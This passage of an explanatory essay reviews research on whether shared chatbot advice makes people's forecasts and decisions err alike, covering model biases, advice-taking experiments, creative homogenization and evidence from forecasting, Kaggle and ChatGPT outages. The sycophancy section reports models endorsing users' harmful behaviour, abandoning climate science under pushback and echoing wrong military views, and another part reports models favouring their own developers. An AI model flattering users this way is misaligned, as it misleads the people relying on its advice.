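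GPT-4o also predicted that recent trends would continue. Chen and colleagues gave it data from 1,283 contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by expected performance over the following week. GPT-4o ranked stocks higher if they had recently risen, but in these data such stocks tended to fall back, so its rankings predicted the next week's performance worse than chance.

Other companies' models made similar forecasts. GPT-4o's forecasts for the American stock market as a whole had a correlation of 0.74 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.67 with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures compare the forecasts themselves, so they avoid the flaw in Spiro's error correlations. Two good forecasters would also agree to some extent if they were given the same past returns, as these models were. But GPT-4o and Claude gave almost the same weight to recent returns, so they also shared the mistake.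 The evidence of optimism comes mainly from GPT-4o.

Better prompts only partly fixed the forecasts. The most effective prompt asked GPT-4o to consider research on people's tendency to extrapolate and then rewrite its own instructions, which reduced the extrapolation by about 30%. According to Markus’ Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a similar approach did little to reduce the optimism. GPT-4o was also more optimistic when given a chart of returns than a chart of prices, so two investors who supplied different charts could get different advice about the same stock.

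Like the models, investors extrapolate from recent returns and finance executives are overconfident. Markus' Academy reports that outcomes fell within executives' 80% confidence ranges only 36% of the time, compared with about 69% for GPT-4o's ranges. An executive who adopted GPT-4o's ranges would usually be better calibrated. But investors who share the model's optimism could still move prices together.

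### A business simulation that contradicts the strategy study

Models that recommend thinking long term do not always do so when they run a simulated company. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026), 34 models managed a battery company in a business-school teaching simulation. Over eight periods, each model divided a research budget between an established technology, which brought in about 80% of the company's initial revenue, and a new one. Each model's score combined total profit, total revenue and the new technology's final revenue.

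Performance improved with each generation of models until early 2025, when several models beat the average of 249 MBA students who had played before. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all from mid-to-late 2025, scored below both the earlier models and the students. They earned high profits but concentrated on the established technology and invested too little in the new one. A company that gave profit more weight than the combined score does might have been satisfied with these results.

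This result contradicts the strategy study, in which models recommended long-term plans and ChatGPT favoured exploring new opportunities. In the simulation, GPT-5 favoured the existing business. The two studies seem to measure different things, because the strategy study asked models to choose between two phrases, while the simulation had them allocate a budget after reading customer data and last year's results. An executive who gives a chatbot the company's accounts may therefore get advice closer to the simulation's results, although the models there acted as managers, not advisers.

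The simulation is weaker evidence against shared leanings themselves, because leading models from three companies made the same kind of mistake. That mistake resembles the preference for existing plans that Wynes and colleagues found. The simulation does show that a shared leaning can change within a year. Executives who kept using an early-2025 model would have received different advice from those who upgraded.

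### Games in which models differ

Models differ much more in how willing they are to cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games from economics, against each other and against fixed strategies. In one game, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each a round if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but both players do better if they keep cooperating.

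Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models were closer together on coordination, with scores from 0.62 to 0.85, and most took few risks. Affonso suggests that models learn the logic of games from similar text, while each company's later training determines how cooperative they are. If so, whether models lean the same way depends on the kind of question.

The 48-fold difference is larger than most users would encounter, because GPT-5 Nano is a very small, cheap model. Among the developers' larger models, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro about 56% and GPT-5.4 about 48%. These differences are still large enough to matter, and they were larger in the final round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds and Gemini 3 Pro in none.

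These differences don't help a group that mostly uses one chatbot, and they can change with an update. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A firm that changed nothing could get the opposite advice after an upgrade.

Models from different companies can also differ in how they respond to mentions of their own developers. *Value Leakage* (2026) showed models a social media post that mentioned an AI company, then asked how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3% higher when the post mentioned Anthropic, its developer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one about 4% lower when the post mentioned Google. Such leanings would partly cancel out across users of different chatbots, though they are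 small compared with the gap in the Waterloo study.

### When the chatbot agrees with the user

Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking, which is called sycophancy. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo and others argue that models repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them. TechTarget describes how a chatbot can take a chief executive's initial preference, add supporting arguments and return it as a polished recommendation. If so, leaders who start with different views will get different advice, which would make their decisions more varied.

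A study in *Science* found that all 11 leading AI systems it tested were sycophantic to some degree, the Associated Press (2026) reports. When users described harmful behaviour, the models endorsed it 47% of the time, according to Stanford University (2026). BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) also reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly get popular models to abandon established climate science by pushing back.

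The treasurers' example shows what this does to shared advice. Suppose a treasurer expects a grant of 120 million and mentions this figure. The chatbot would otherwise have answered 100, but it moves halfway towards the treasurer and answers 110. The treasurer then moves halfway towards the advice and reports 115, where an independent answer would have led to 110. If s is how far the chatbot moves towards the user's figure, from 0 to 1, the treasurer's final error is

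(1 − w(1 − s))e + w(1 − s)b

This is the earlier formula with the weight on advice reduced from w to w(1 − s). With both w and s at 0.5, the effective weight is 0.25. When the treasurers' own errors are independent, sycophancy reduces the error of the group average from 2.5 to 1.5, but it also makes the advice less useful to each treasurer, whose typical error rises from 5.6 to 7.6.

A chatbot that agreed completely with each treasurer would leave their decisions as far apart as they would have been without it. To push those decisions further apart, it would have to exaggerate each treasurer's views or make the treasurer more confident about acting on them.

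### When agreement leaves the shared leaning in place

Sycophancy does not help a group whose members already share a mistake. If the treasurers' errors correlate at 0.3, a chatbot that moves halfway towards each treasurer's figure repeats part of their shared mistake. It reduces the error of the group average from 5.5 to 4.3, whereas a chatbot that did not adjust its answer would reduce it to 3.7. Armed forces may be especially exposed to this problem because officers in one command learn the same doctrine. *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) warns that military decision-support systems may align their answers with the user's view even when that view is wrong.

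A chatbot can agree with users only if they have a view and reveal it. A treasurer who asks a neutral question gets the chatbot's own leaning in full. Chen and colleagues, who used separate sessions, and Collier both tested models with no memory of earlier conversations, so their results show roughly what a user gets when the chatbot knows nothing about them. Many people ask for advice because they haven't formed an opinion, and even experts may have none on technical choices within a larger task. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found that experts analysing data with an AI agent followed its randomly assigned leaning on 86% of such choices.

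A chatbot can also agree with most users and still push them in one direction. Suppose 50 treasurers want to wait and 50 want to borrow. The chatbot agrees with 45 of the first group but only 25 of the second, and tells the other 25 would-be borrowers to wait. It looks sycophantic because it agreed with 70 of the 100, but it also told 70 of them to wait. To detect this, researchers would need to ask the same question once with the user favouring each side and compare how often the model agrees.

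Sycophancy may explain part of the status quo result. A staffer who mentions an existing policy might seem to support it, and the University of Waterloo describes the chatbots as reinforcing decisions users had already made. But a staffer who asks about repealing a policy might equally seem to oppose it. Telling the chatbot which outcome the staffer prefers would help separate sycophancy from a bias toward the status quo.

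*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence on which force is stronger. In its experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average, even though the model flattered them and gave them more arguments for their own side. Most experts surveyed beforehand had predicted the opposite. The effect appeared in both moral and non-moral decisions, and in both simple and complex ones. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect.

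Schwardmann attributes the effect to useful information in the advice, which usually outweighed the flattery. A shared leaning could also make people's choices converge, so convergence alone doesn't show that the choices improved. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that sycophancy will normally cancel out shared advice. The model was about as sycophantic as other leading models, and Schwardmann found no sign that sycophancy was increasing among them.

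## Experiments with people who take AI advice

Tests of AI models can detect a tilt in their advice, but finding out whether it affects decisions requires experiments with people. Most of these experiments follow a design that psychologists developed to study human advisers, in which participants give a first answer, receive advice and then give a final answer. Researchers calculate the weight on advice by dividing the change in a participant's answer by the distance between the first answer and the advice. If a treasurer first expects a grant of 120 million, reads a forecast of 100 million and settles on 115 million, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. For yes-or-no questions, researchers count how often people who disagreed with the advice switched to it.

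Research reviewed in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that people usually give advice less weight than their own view. Studies conflict on whether people trust algorithms more or less than human advisers, and recent evidence suggests that the type of adviser makes little difference. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), about 420 people talked to a language model, talked to a human adviser or got no advice. They preferred the model's advice, but neither adviser measurably changed what people did when a reward was at stake. An experiment of that size could miss a small effect, and even a small effect matters if correlated advice pushes many people in the same direction.

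### Two measures that most studies omit

The weight on advice describes how individuals respond. To test whether shared advice shifts many decisions at once, researchers also need to know whether different people's answers cluster and whether their average moves. They need both measures because either alone can mislead, but most studies report neither.

In the example of the hundred treasurers, suppose private errors are again about 10 and the weight on advice is 0.5. If they all consult one chatbot, the spread of their estimates falls from 10 to 5. If each consults a different adviser, equally accurate but independent, the spread still falls to about 5.6. Any reasonably accurate advice pulls in people who were far out, so a narrower spread alone hardly shows whether they shared a source. The average does show this, because it stays close to the truth with a hundred independent advisers but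 moves by half of the chatbot's error when everyone consults one chatbot. But the average can also move because people were wrong beforehand and the advice corrected them. A good test therefore measures both the spread and the average and compares them with a right answer.

### Executives forecasting a share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. Each participant saw a chart of recent share prices for the chipmaker Nvidia and privately predicted the price a month ahead. Some then discussed the question in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to colleagues. Everyone then made a second forecast.

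*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports on two groups of executives who started from similar forecasts. Those who consulted ChatGPT then raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' revised forecasts were more accurate.

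The accuracy result is weaker than it looks because every executive was forecasting the same share price over the same month. However many took part, there was only one outcome, and cautious forecasts happened to be closer to it. If Nvidia's price had shot up, the same $5.11 would have made the ChatGPT users more accurate.

The upward shift is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the month turned out. It also fits the optimism and trend-following that Chen and colleagues found in models' own forecasts. Nvidia's price had risen a great deal, and the version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data to check the trend against. With a share that had been falling, the same trend-following might have made executives too pessimistic.

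Talking to peers also moved people in one direction, so a common shift is not unique to chatbots. The experiment had no group that reconsidered its forecasts without consulting anyone, which makes it hard to say how much of either shift came from the consultation. Parra-Moyano and colleagues also concluded that ChatGPT made executives overconfident, based partly on the finding that more of them gave forecasts with decimals. Some of that increase could come from executives splitting the difference between a round number and a chatbot's figure, which often produces decimals however unsure the person is.

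### Shared advice that made errors less alike

The clearest evidence against the worry comes from two field experiments at a hospital in China, reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 576 medical trainees learning to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. The AI was a specialised image classifier, not a chatbot, but every trainee who had help got it from the same system. In the first experiment, 336 trainees attended a workshop and then classified 30 scans as benign or malignant. Each trainee had the AI's help only in the workshop, only while classifying, at both stages or at neither.

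He and colleagues then formed every possible committee of three trainees within each group and took a majority vote. They compared each group's result with what its committees would have achieved if the members' errors had been independent:

| When trainees had the AI | One trainee correct | Majority of three correct | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
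| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| While classifying only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

The difference between the last two columns is the loss from shared errors. It was 5.1 points without AI and 2.3 points when trainees had the AI while classifying, so a shared adviser made their mistakes less alike. The trainees had attended the same lecture and found the same scans misleading. The AI made different mistakes, so taking some of its advice reduced the mistakes they had in common.

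The trainees also rejected much of the AI's bad advice. Those who had the AI only while classifying went against it 67% of the time when it was wrong, but only 23% of the time when it was right. The AI alone classified 83.3% of the scans correctly, and a committee whose members all copied it would have done no better. Committees of trainees who had the AI at both stages beat it, with 88.8% correct, because their members did not always follow it.

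The AI was wrong on only five of the 30 scans, so the experiment gives limited evidence about how trainees respond to its errors. Trainees may also have been able to see the mistakes on those five scans, whereas a chatbot's error about next year's state grant would be harder to spot.

An experiment with forecasters also found no consistent evidence that AI advice makes a crowd's combined forecast worse. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, including the Dow Jones transport index and the number of refugees reaching Europe by sea. Some used a GPT-4 assistant instructed to forecast well, others used one instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and a control group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues had expected the assistants to damage the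 combined forecast by making individual forecasts more alike.

Both assistants cut individual errors by about a quarter, even though the deliberately biased one gave poor forecasts when asked directly. Its numbers were too high on all six questions, by 13% to 471%. It overestimated the number of commercial flights in operation by 46%, yet its users came closer to the truth than anyone else, so they evidently did not just copy that figure. They may have distrusted it, or the assistant may have given different numbers in different conversations, since the researchers had set the temperature at 0.8. The experiment does not show what would happen with a much better model whose errors are smaller and more believable.

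### Essays, stories and lists of ideas

Researchers have measured bunching most often in creative work. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI to people working alone. The AI users' output was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation, according to a conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI users would be higher than a random score from the unaided group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, found an effect more than twice as large, but from only six measurements.

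The narrowing was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, contrasts improving public transport with listing uses for a paperclip. Officials' and executives' questions look more like the transport problem. A few studies also suggest that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using the AI, but de Rooij and Biskjaer treat this finding as preliminary.

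How similar people's ideas become depends a good deal on what the model contributes. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people wrote metaphors alone, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI polishing their own ideas. The AI's ideas made the metaphors less varied as a group, but its polishing did not. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied than they were at the start when an assistant asked them questions. An assistant that made suggestions narrowed the range of ideas when people looked for unusual uses for objects, but not when they invented products.

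Varying the source of the suggestions may help too. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers who received one AI-written idea produced stories that were slightly more alike than those of unaided writers, with similarity scores of about 90.8 and 90.0. A repeat in *Epitome* (2025) also found that AI ideas made stories more alike. But the effect disappeared in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), where the ideas came from ten AI personas deliberately made different from one another. That experiment had only 97 writers, compared with 293 in the original, but its results still make a rise in similarity as large as the original's unlikely. With one AI idea, similarity fell by an estimated 0.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly one point either way.

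Nobody averages stories, and a reader loses little if two strangers write similar ones. For decisions such as borrowing, the findings on stories and metaphors matter mainly when someone is listing the options. If a hundred treasurers ask a chatbot what they could do about the roads, and each gets the same four suggestions, a fifth option may never reach any council. A treasurer who already has a plan and asks for criticism runs less of this risk.

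### Asking more than one model

A treasurer worried about one chatbot's mistakes can ask another. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested something similar with 247 essay writers. Some worked alone, some with either ChatGPT or Claude, and some with both models in different roles. For an argumentative essay, one model raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. Using one assistant or two improved the essays by a similar amount.

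Writers who used one assistant had slightly more similar ideas than people writing alone, scoring 0.748 on a similarity scale compared with 0.735. Writers who used two assistants scored 0.737, practically the same as those who used none. The one-assistant group's ideas were more alike even though it included users of both models, which came from different companies. The different roles, rather than the different models, may therefore have preserved variety in the two-assistant group, but the experiment cannot separate these effects. About 40% of the people recruited did not produce usable essays, and the difference between one assistant and two could be chance (p = 0.065).

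In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people in Japan advice from panels of one, three or five AIs on questions with a right answer. The participants predicted whether Americans in an old census earned more than $50,000, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed-daters would want a second meeting. Each adviser was a decision tree, a program that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, rather than a chatbot. GPT-4o put the tree's reasons into ordinary sentences. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were each right on exactly 70% of the cases but differed in which ones they got wrong.

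People with three advisers were right on 73.7% of the income questions, compared with 70.6% for people with one, and did about four points better on the dating questions. They did not do significantly better on the reoffending questions. Five advisers were no better than three on any task.

Whether the advisers agreed made much more difference than how many there were. The table shows what people did with panels of three:

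| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel's answer | Switched to a divided panel's majority | Kept a right answer when a unanimous panel was wrong | Kept a right answer when a divided panel's majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

On the income questions, when all three AIs gave the same wrong answer, people who had been right gave up their answer about four times out of five. When one AI disagreed with the other two, most of them kept it. Following a unanimous panel was usually sensible here, because the trees made different mistakes and were mostly right when they all agreed. A panel of chatbots would probably be unanimously wrong more often, because their errors overlap more. If people reacted to it the same way, they would give up right answers on the questions where the chatbots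 share a mistake.

The tasks probably made people more willing to follow the advice, because few people in Japan have a strong view about American incomes in 1994, whereas a city treasurer knows the city's budget. Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some of the panels a more human-like tone, which did not, on average, increase the pressure to conform.

### How often good advisers disagree

One drawback of advisers with varied mistakes is that they disagree in front of the user. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often this happens, assuming that every adviser is equally accurate and errs independently. They call a panel visibly split if at least two advisers take each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but the panel is visibly split on about 61% of questions.

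If each adviser is right 70% of the time, splits outnumber correct majorities in panels of 14 or more. If each is right 60% of the time, this happens in panels of six or more. It never happens if each is right at least 80% of the time. A treasurer who treats every disagreement as a sign that the chatbots' answers are unreliable will therefore ignore a lot of good advice.

The closeness of a vote affects how likely the majority is to be right. Suppose 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 94% chance of being right. If the vote is 8 to 6, the chance falls to about 85%. In a panel of five such advisers, a 3–2 majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. In Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of five, people's accuracy did not improve after a 3–2 split. They attribute this to confusion, though caution would also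 have been a reasonable response.

Users can apply the same calculation to detect shared mistakes. Five independent chatbots that are each right 80% of the time should disagree on about two-thirds of questions. If they agree on nearly everything, either the questions are easy or the chatbots are not independent. Sasahara and colleagues use the term "dissent deficit" for a shortage of disagreement that remains after allowing for question difficulty and differences in accuracy. An association that collected many treasurers' questions might detect such a deficit, but a treasurer who asks one question a year would never have enough answers to do so.

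### Counting the same evidence twice

People seem to be poor at allowing for correlation between signals. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas in which both individuals and small groups often showed correlation neglect, treating correlated signals as independent.

Suppose a treasurer has a private estimate of 120, with a typical error of 10, and consults three chatbots whose answers average 100. Each chatbot has a typical error of 5, and their errors correlate at 0.8. The best weight on the chatbots' average is about 0.82, which gives a final estimate of 103.6. A treasurer who thinks the chatbots' errors are independent gives their average a weight of 0.92 and reports 101.5.

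This mistake raises the treasurer's typical error only from 4.2 to 4.4. But asking more chatbots has made the treasurer more confident, and a treasurer who believes the error is 2.8 might set aside too small a reserve. If all hundred treasurers consult the same three chatbots and make the same mistake, the error of their average rises from 3.8 to 4.3.

A person who consults only one chatbot can also count evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses people who treat their own judgment and the AI's as separate evidence when the two overlap. For example, a treasurer might read a ministry's press release and expect a generous grant, then hear the same from a chatbot that drew on that press release. The treasurer has one piece of evidence but may feel that there are two. Treating the two judgments as separate is correct if they have nothing in common.

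People behave less extremely with a real AI. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), AI help raised workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%. The researchers could rule out that workers completely ignored the overlap, but could not measure how much they allowed for it. The workers' bigger mistake was trusting the AI too little. They were right 85% of the time with GPT-4o's help, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone.

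Distrust lowers the weight people give to advice and correlation neglect raises it, so in practice the two may partly cancel out. How much they do depends on whether the advisers agree. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were reluctant to follow advisers who disagreed with each other but followed unanimous ones, so distrust protects people least when all the chatbots make the same mistake.

### Answering before asking

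One remedy is to have a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a version of this called a hybrid confirmation tree. If the person and the AI agree, their answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In every dataset the researchers examined, this was more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides. They attribute the difference to people's limited ability to tell good AI advice from bad.

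Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The procedure then gives the right answer in about 83% of cases, slightly more than the AI alone, and needs a second person in 38% of them. Now suppose a hundred organisations face a question that the AI gets wrong. All hundred are wrong if they follow the AI, compared with about 51 if they use the procedure and 30 if they use no AI. The procedure does worse than using no AI here because the AI's wrong answer counts as a vote in every organisation. If people tend to make the same mistakes as the AI, the first person will more often confirm the error, and those cases will not go to a second person.

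The hospital experiments hint that timing matters. Trainees who saw the AI's analysis only in the workshop, before they had classified any scans, became more accurate, but their errors were slightly more alike than those of trainees who never had the AI. Their committees fell 6.4 points short of what independent errors would have allowed, compared with 5.1 points for committees of trainees who never had the AI. In the second experiment, some trainees had the AI for only the first 15 scans. Their later, unaided diagnoses were more accurate than those of trainees who had never had it, and their errors were less alike. He and colleagues suggest that people learn more from an AI while working on cases than from watching it analyse examples. The second result contrasts with the creative studies in which ideas stayed more alike after the AI was removed, though the tasks and the kinds of AI were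 very different.

Timing also affects how far the other experiments apply outside the laboratory. The executives who forecast Nvidia's price and the people who received advice from panels had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which most people who open a chatbot do not do. The standard design may therefore underestimate how much weight people give to advice when they have no view of their own, and how closely their answers bunch together as a result. An experiment could test this by giving half of a group of treasurers the chatbot before they make an estimate and the other half afterwards, then comparing the spread and average of the two halves' final estimates.

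## Evidence from real decisions since 2022

Researchers can control who sees the chatbot's advice in an experiment, but not in real decisions, where people choose whether to ask, rarely publish what they asked, and follow the same news. Suppose 40 of the hundred treasurers told their councils to wait in 2022 and 70 did so in 2025. The chatbot's tilt could explain the change, but so could higher interest rates, a ministry circular or a training course that many treasurers took. Comparing chatbot users with non-users only partly solves the problem, because the users may also work for larger cities or hold different views on debt.

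Investment decisions can converge without chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) compares large American investors' stock holdings on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical portfolios). Average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–16 to 0.100 in 2017–22. The paper links the rise to AI, but its data end in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's launch, so chatbots cannot be the cause. Similarity jumped to 0.131 in mid-2020, when every investor faced the same pandemic.

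People and models also move towards the truth as facts arrive. Suppose a crowd of forecasters gives an event a 60% chance, a model gives it 30%, and the event doesn't happen. As evidence accumulates, the crowd drops to 40%, which is closer to the model's answer even if none of the forecasters has ever used a model.

### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Spiro tried to separate these two kinds of movement on Metaculus, the forecasting site that also supplied the questions for the comparison of three companies' models. Spiro used 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro took the crowd's last forecast before 1 November and its first after 1 February 2023, then checked whether the forecast had moved towards the models' answer.

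The crowd's movement had a correlation of 0.20 with the models' position (p = 0.007). Part of that correlation may be automatic, because Spiro measured both from the same starting forecast. If the crowd's October forecast happened to be too high, it would tend to fall later, and the models' answer would probably be below it too.

Spiro then allowed for movement towards the outcome, again counted as 1 or 0:

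change in forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (models' answer − old forecast)

The last term is the crowd's extra movement towards the models. If the models' answer was 20 percentage points below the crowd's, the crowd's answer fell by an extra half a percentage point. This effect could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

The coefficient works like a weight on advice for the whole crowd. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the crowd is unlikely to have moved more than about 7% of the way to the models' answers. But the test can't rule out modest use. If one forecaster in ten had moved halfway to a model's answer, the average forecast would have moved 5% of the way. The crowd's official forecast might have moved even less, because it is a median, which a minority can hardly shift.

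If the true effect were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only about 23% of the time. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Based on the study's own margin of error, it would take about 1,300.

The dates limit the result further. The later forecasts come from about nine weeks after ChatGPT's launch, before the models that Spiro compared them with were released, so no forecaster could have consulted those models. The test measures whether the first version of ChatGPT had quickly moved a skilled crowd towards answers that later models would give, and it doesn't cover the years since. These forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model, because their average squared error over all 568 questions was 0.084, about half that of the best model.

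The test also doesn't show whether individual forecasters gave similar answers to the same question. Spiro found no change in the variance of the crowd's forecasts, but this was the variance of the medians across questions, not the spread of individual answers within each question.

In a second test, Spiro compared the models' errors with the crowd's across five subjects. The models overestimated the chance of yes by 25 percentage points on technology questions but by only 7 on geopolitics. The crowd's errors varied by subject in much the same way on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch (a correlation of 0.87), but not on later questions (−0.28). Spiro concludes that the models learned biases that people already had, and suggests that forecasters may since have become aware of those biases and corrected for them.

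The first conclusion is plausible, but it rests on only five subjects. The later period had just eight technology questions and six health questions, and luck in how eight questions resolve could easily shift the crowd's average error by 10 points. In Spiro's own check, the change in correlation was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.92).

The early match may also arise partly because the models' errors and the crowd's early errors were measured against mostly the same outcomes. Spiro appears to have calculated one average model error per subject from all 259 questions, 199 of which resolved before the launch. If unusually few technology questions happened to resolve yes, both the models and the crowd would look too optimistic about technology.

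### Programmers who all choose 42

A shared source is easier to detect in arbitrary choices, because neither facts nor good training give people a reason to make the same one. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 entries to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Many of the programs set a "seed", a number that makes their random choices repeatable. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams' novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

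The share of contest entries setting a random seed that chose 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 92% by May 2026. It had been growing by 0.3 percentage points a month before the launch and grew by about 1.2 points a month afterwards. Programmers copying one another could also explain some of the rise, so Burtch looked for entries whose comments read as if an AI had written them. Entries with the most AI-like comments were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than those with the least AI-like comments, after controlling for the contestant and the contest.

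Burtch then measured the style of the code separately from its approach to the problem. Burtch measured style by comparing the words and symbols in each program, and approach by using a code-search model that places programs close together if they do similar things. By mid-2026, the average distance between entries to the same contest had fallen by about 9% in style but had not changed significantly in approach. The pattern was the same among contestants who had been active before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it.

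The finding on approach is less certain than the one on style, because its margin of error includes a decline as fast as the one in style. However, a second measure, roughly the number of independent ways entries differed, also fell for style and not for approach. Contests with more AI-written code still had slightly more similar approaches. For every 10 percentage points of extra AI use, the distance between entries was 0.017 lower in style and 0.009 lower in approach.

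Burtch's explanation is that people make the decisions they care about and leave the rest to the AI. Contestants' variable names and ways of loading data converged, but their choices of machine-learning method did not. City treasurers might likewise decide for themselves whether to borrow but let the chatbot fill in next year's inflation rate. If a hundred treasurers do that, they share an assumption that can determine whether borrowing looks affordable. Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something their rivals missed, an incentive treasurers don't have.

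### Trading when ChatGPT is down

Lin Pengkai and two colleagues at Singapore Management University studied eight ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023. Each outage cut off access to ChatGPT for an hour or two without changing the news. Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market* that trading volume fell by about 10% of its average level. The drop didn't begin until about 30 minutes into an outage, and it was larger for companies with news that day. This is good evidence that investors used ChatGPT to interpret news, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT led them to the same conclusions.

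*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) compares trading in 2,340 stocks during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading in the same minutes on the five previous trading days. The study focuses on retail investors, meaning individuals who trade their own money, who made about 6% fewer trades during outages. Three indicators of disagreement between investors rose, which Xiaoxue He takes as evidence that ChatGPT normally makes beliefs more alike. But all three infer disagreement from unusually heavy trading in a stock, which can have other causes.

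The investors' orders give a more direct test. If ChatGPT were leading more people to trade on the same side, buying and selling would be more lopsided when it was working. The gap between buying and selling averaged 29% of retail trades and did not change significantly during outages. The balance between buyers and sellers was about 1% steadier over time when ChatGPT was working.

Xiaoxue He also measured how much different stocks moved together, using the share of all movement that the single strongest common pattern accounts for:

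| What moved together | ChatGPT working | ChatGPT down |
|---|---|---|
| Prices within an industry | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| Prices across the market | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| Retail orders within an industry | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Retail orders across the market | 3.2% | 3.0% |

Prices moved together much less during outages, but retail orders changed only slightly, and the difference in the last row could be due to chance. Market-wide volatility was 27.5% lower during outages, a large difference to attribute to a 6% drop in retail trades. Every stock shares the same market-wide movement, so including more stocks doesn't enlarge the sample for that comparison, which is 21 outages and about a hundred ordinary days. Dramatic news on a few of those ordinary days could account for much of the gap.

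Price movements after retail investors sold are the best evidence of a shared mistake. When ChatGPT was working, prices were lower for several minutes after heavy selling and recovered within three to five days, as if the sellers had overreacted. The recovery was weaker when the selling took place during an outage. Lin and colleagues also found that prices moved less during outages, but they attributed this to a drop in informed trading. They think ChatGPT helps investors act on real information, and they found that prices reflected companies' prospects better in the long run.

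Investors who consult different chatbots may get different views. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, gave news headlines from 2023 and 2024 to six companies' models and asked how each story would affect the share price. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi venture, four models judged the news good for the next day's price and two judged it bad. Across all the headlines, stocks on which the models disagreed had more retail buying and more retail selling, with little change in the balance between them. Ambiguous news could produce the same pattern, because people disagree about it too. But disagreement between the models also predicted lower returns over the following week, and this link was 67% weaker during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some investors were acting on the models' answers.

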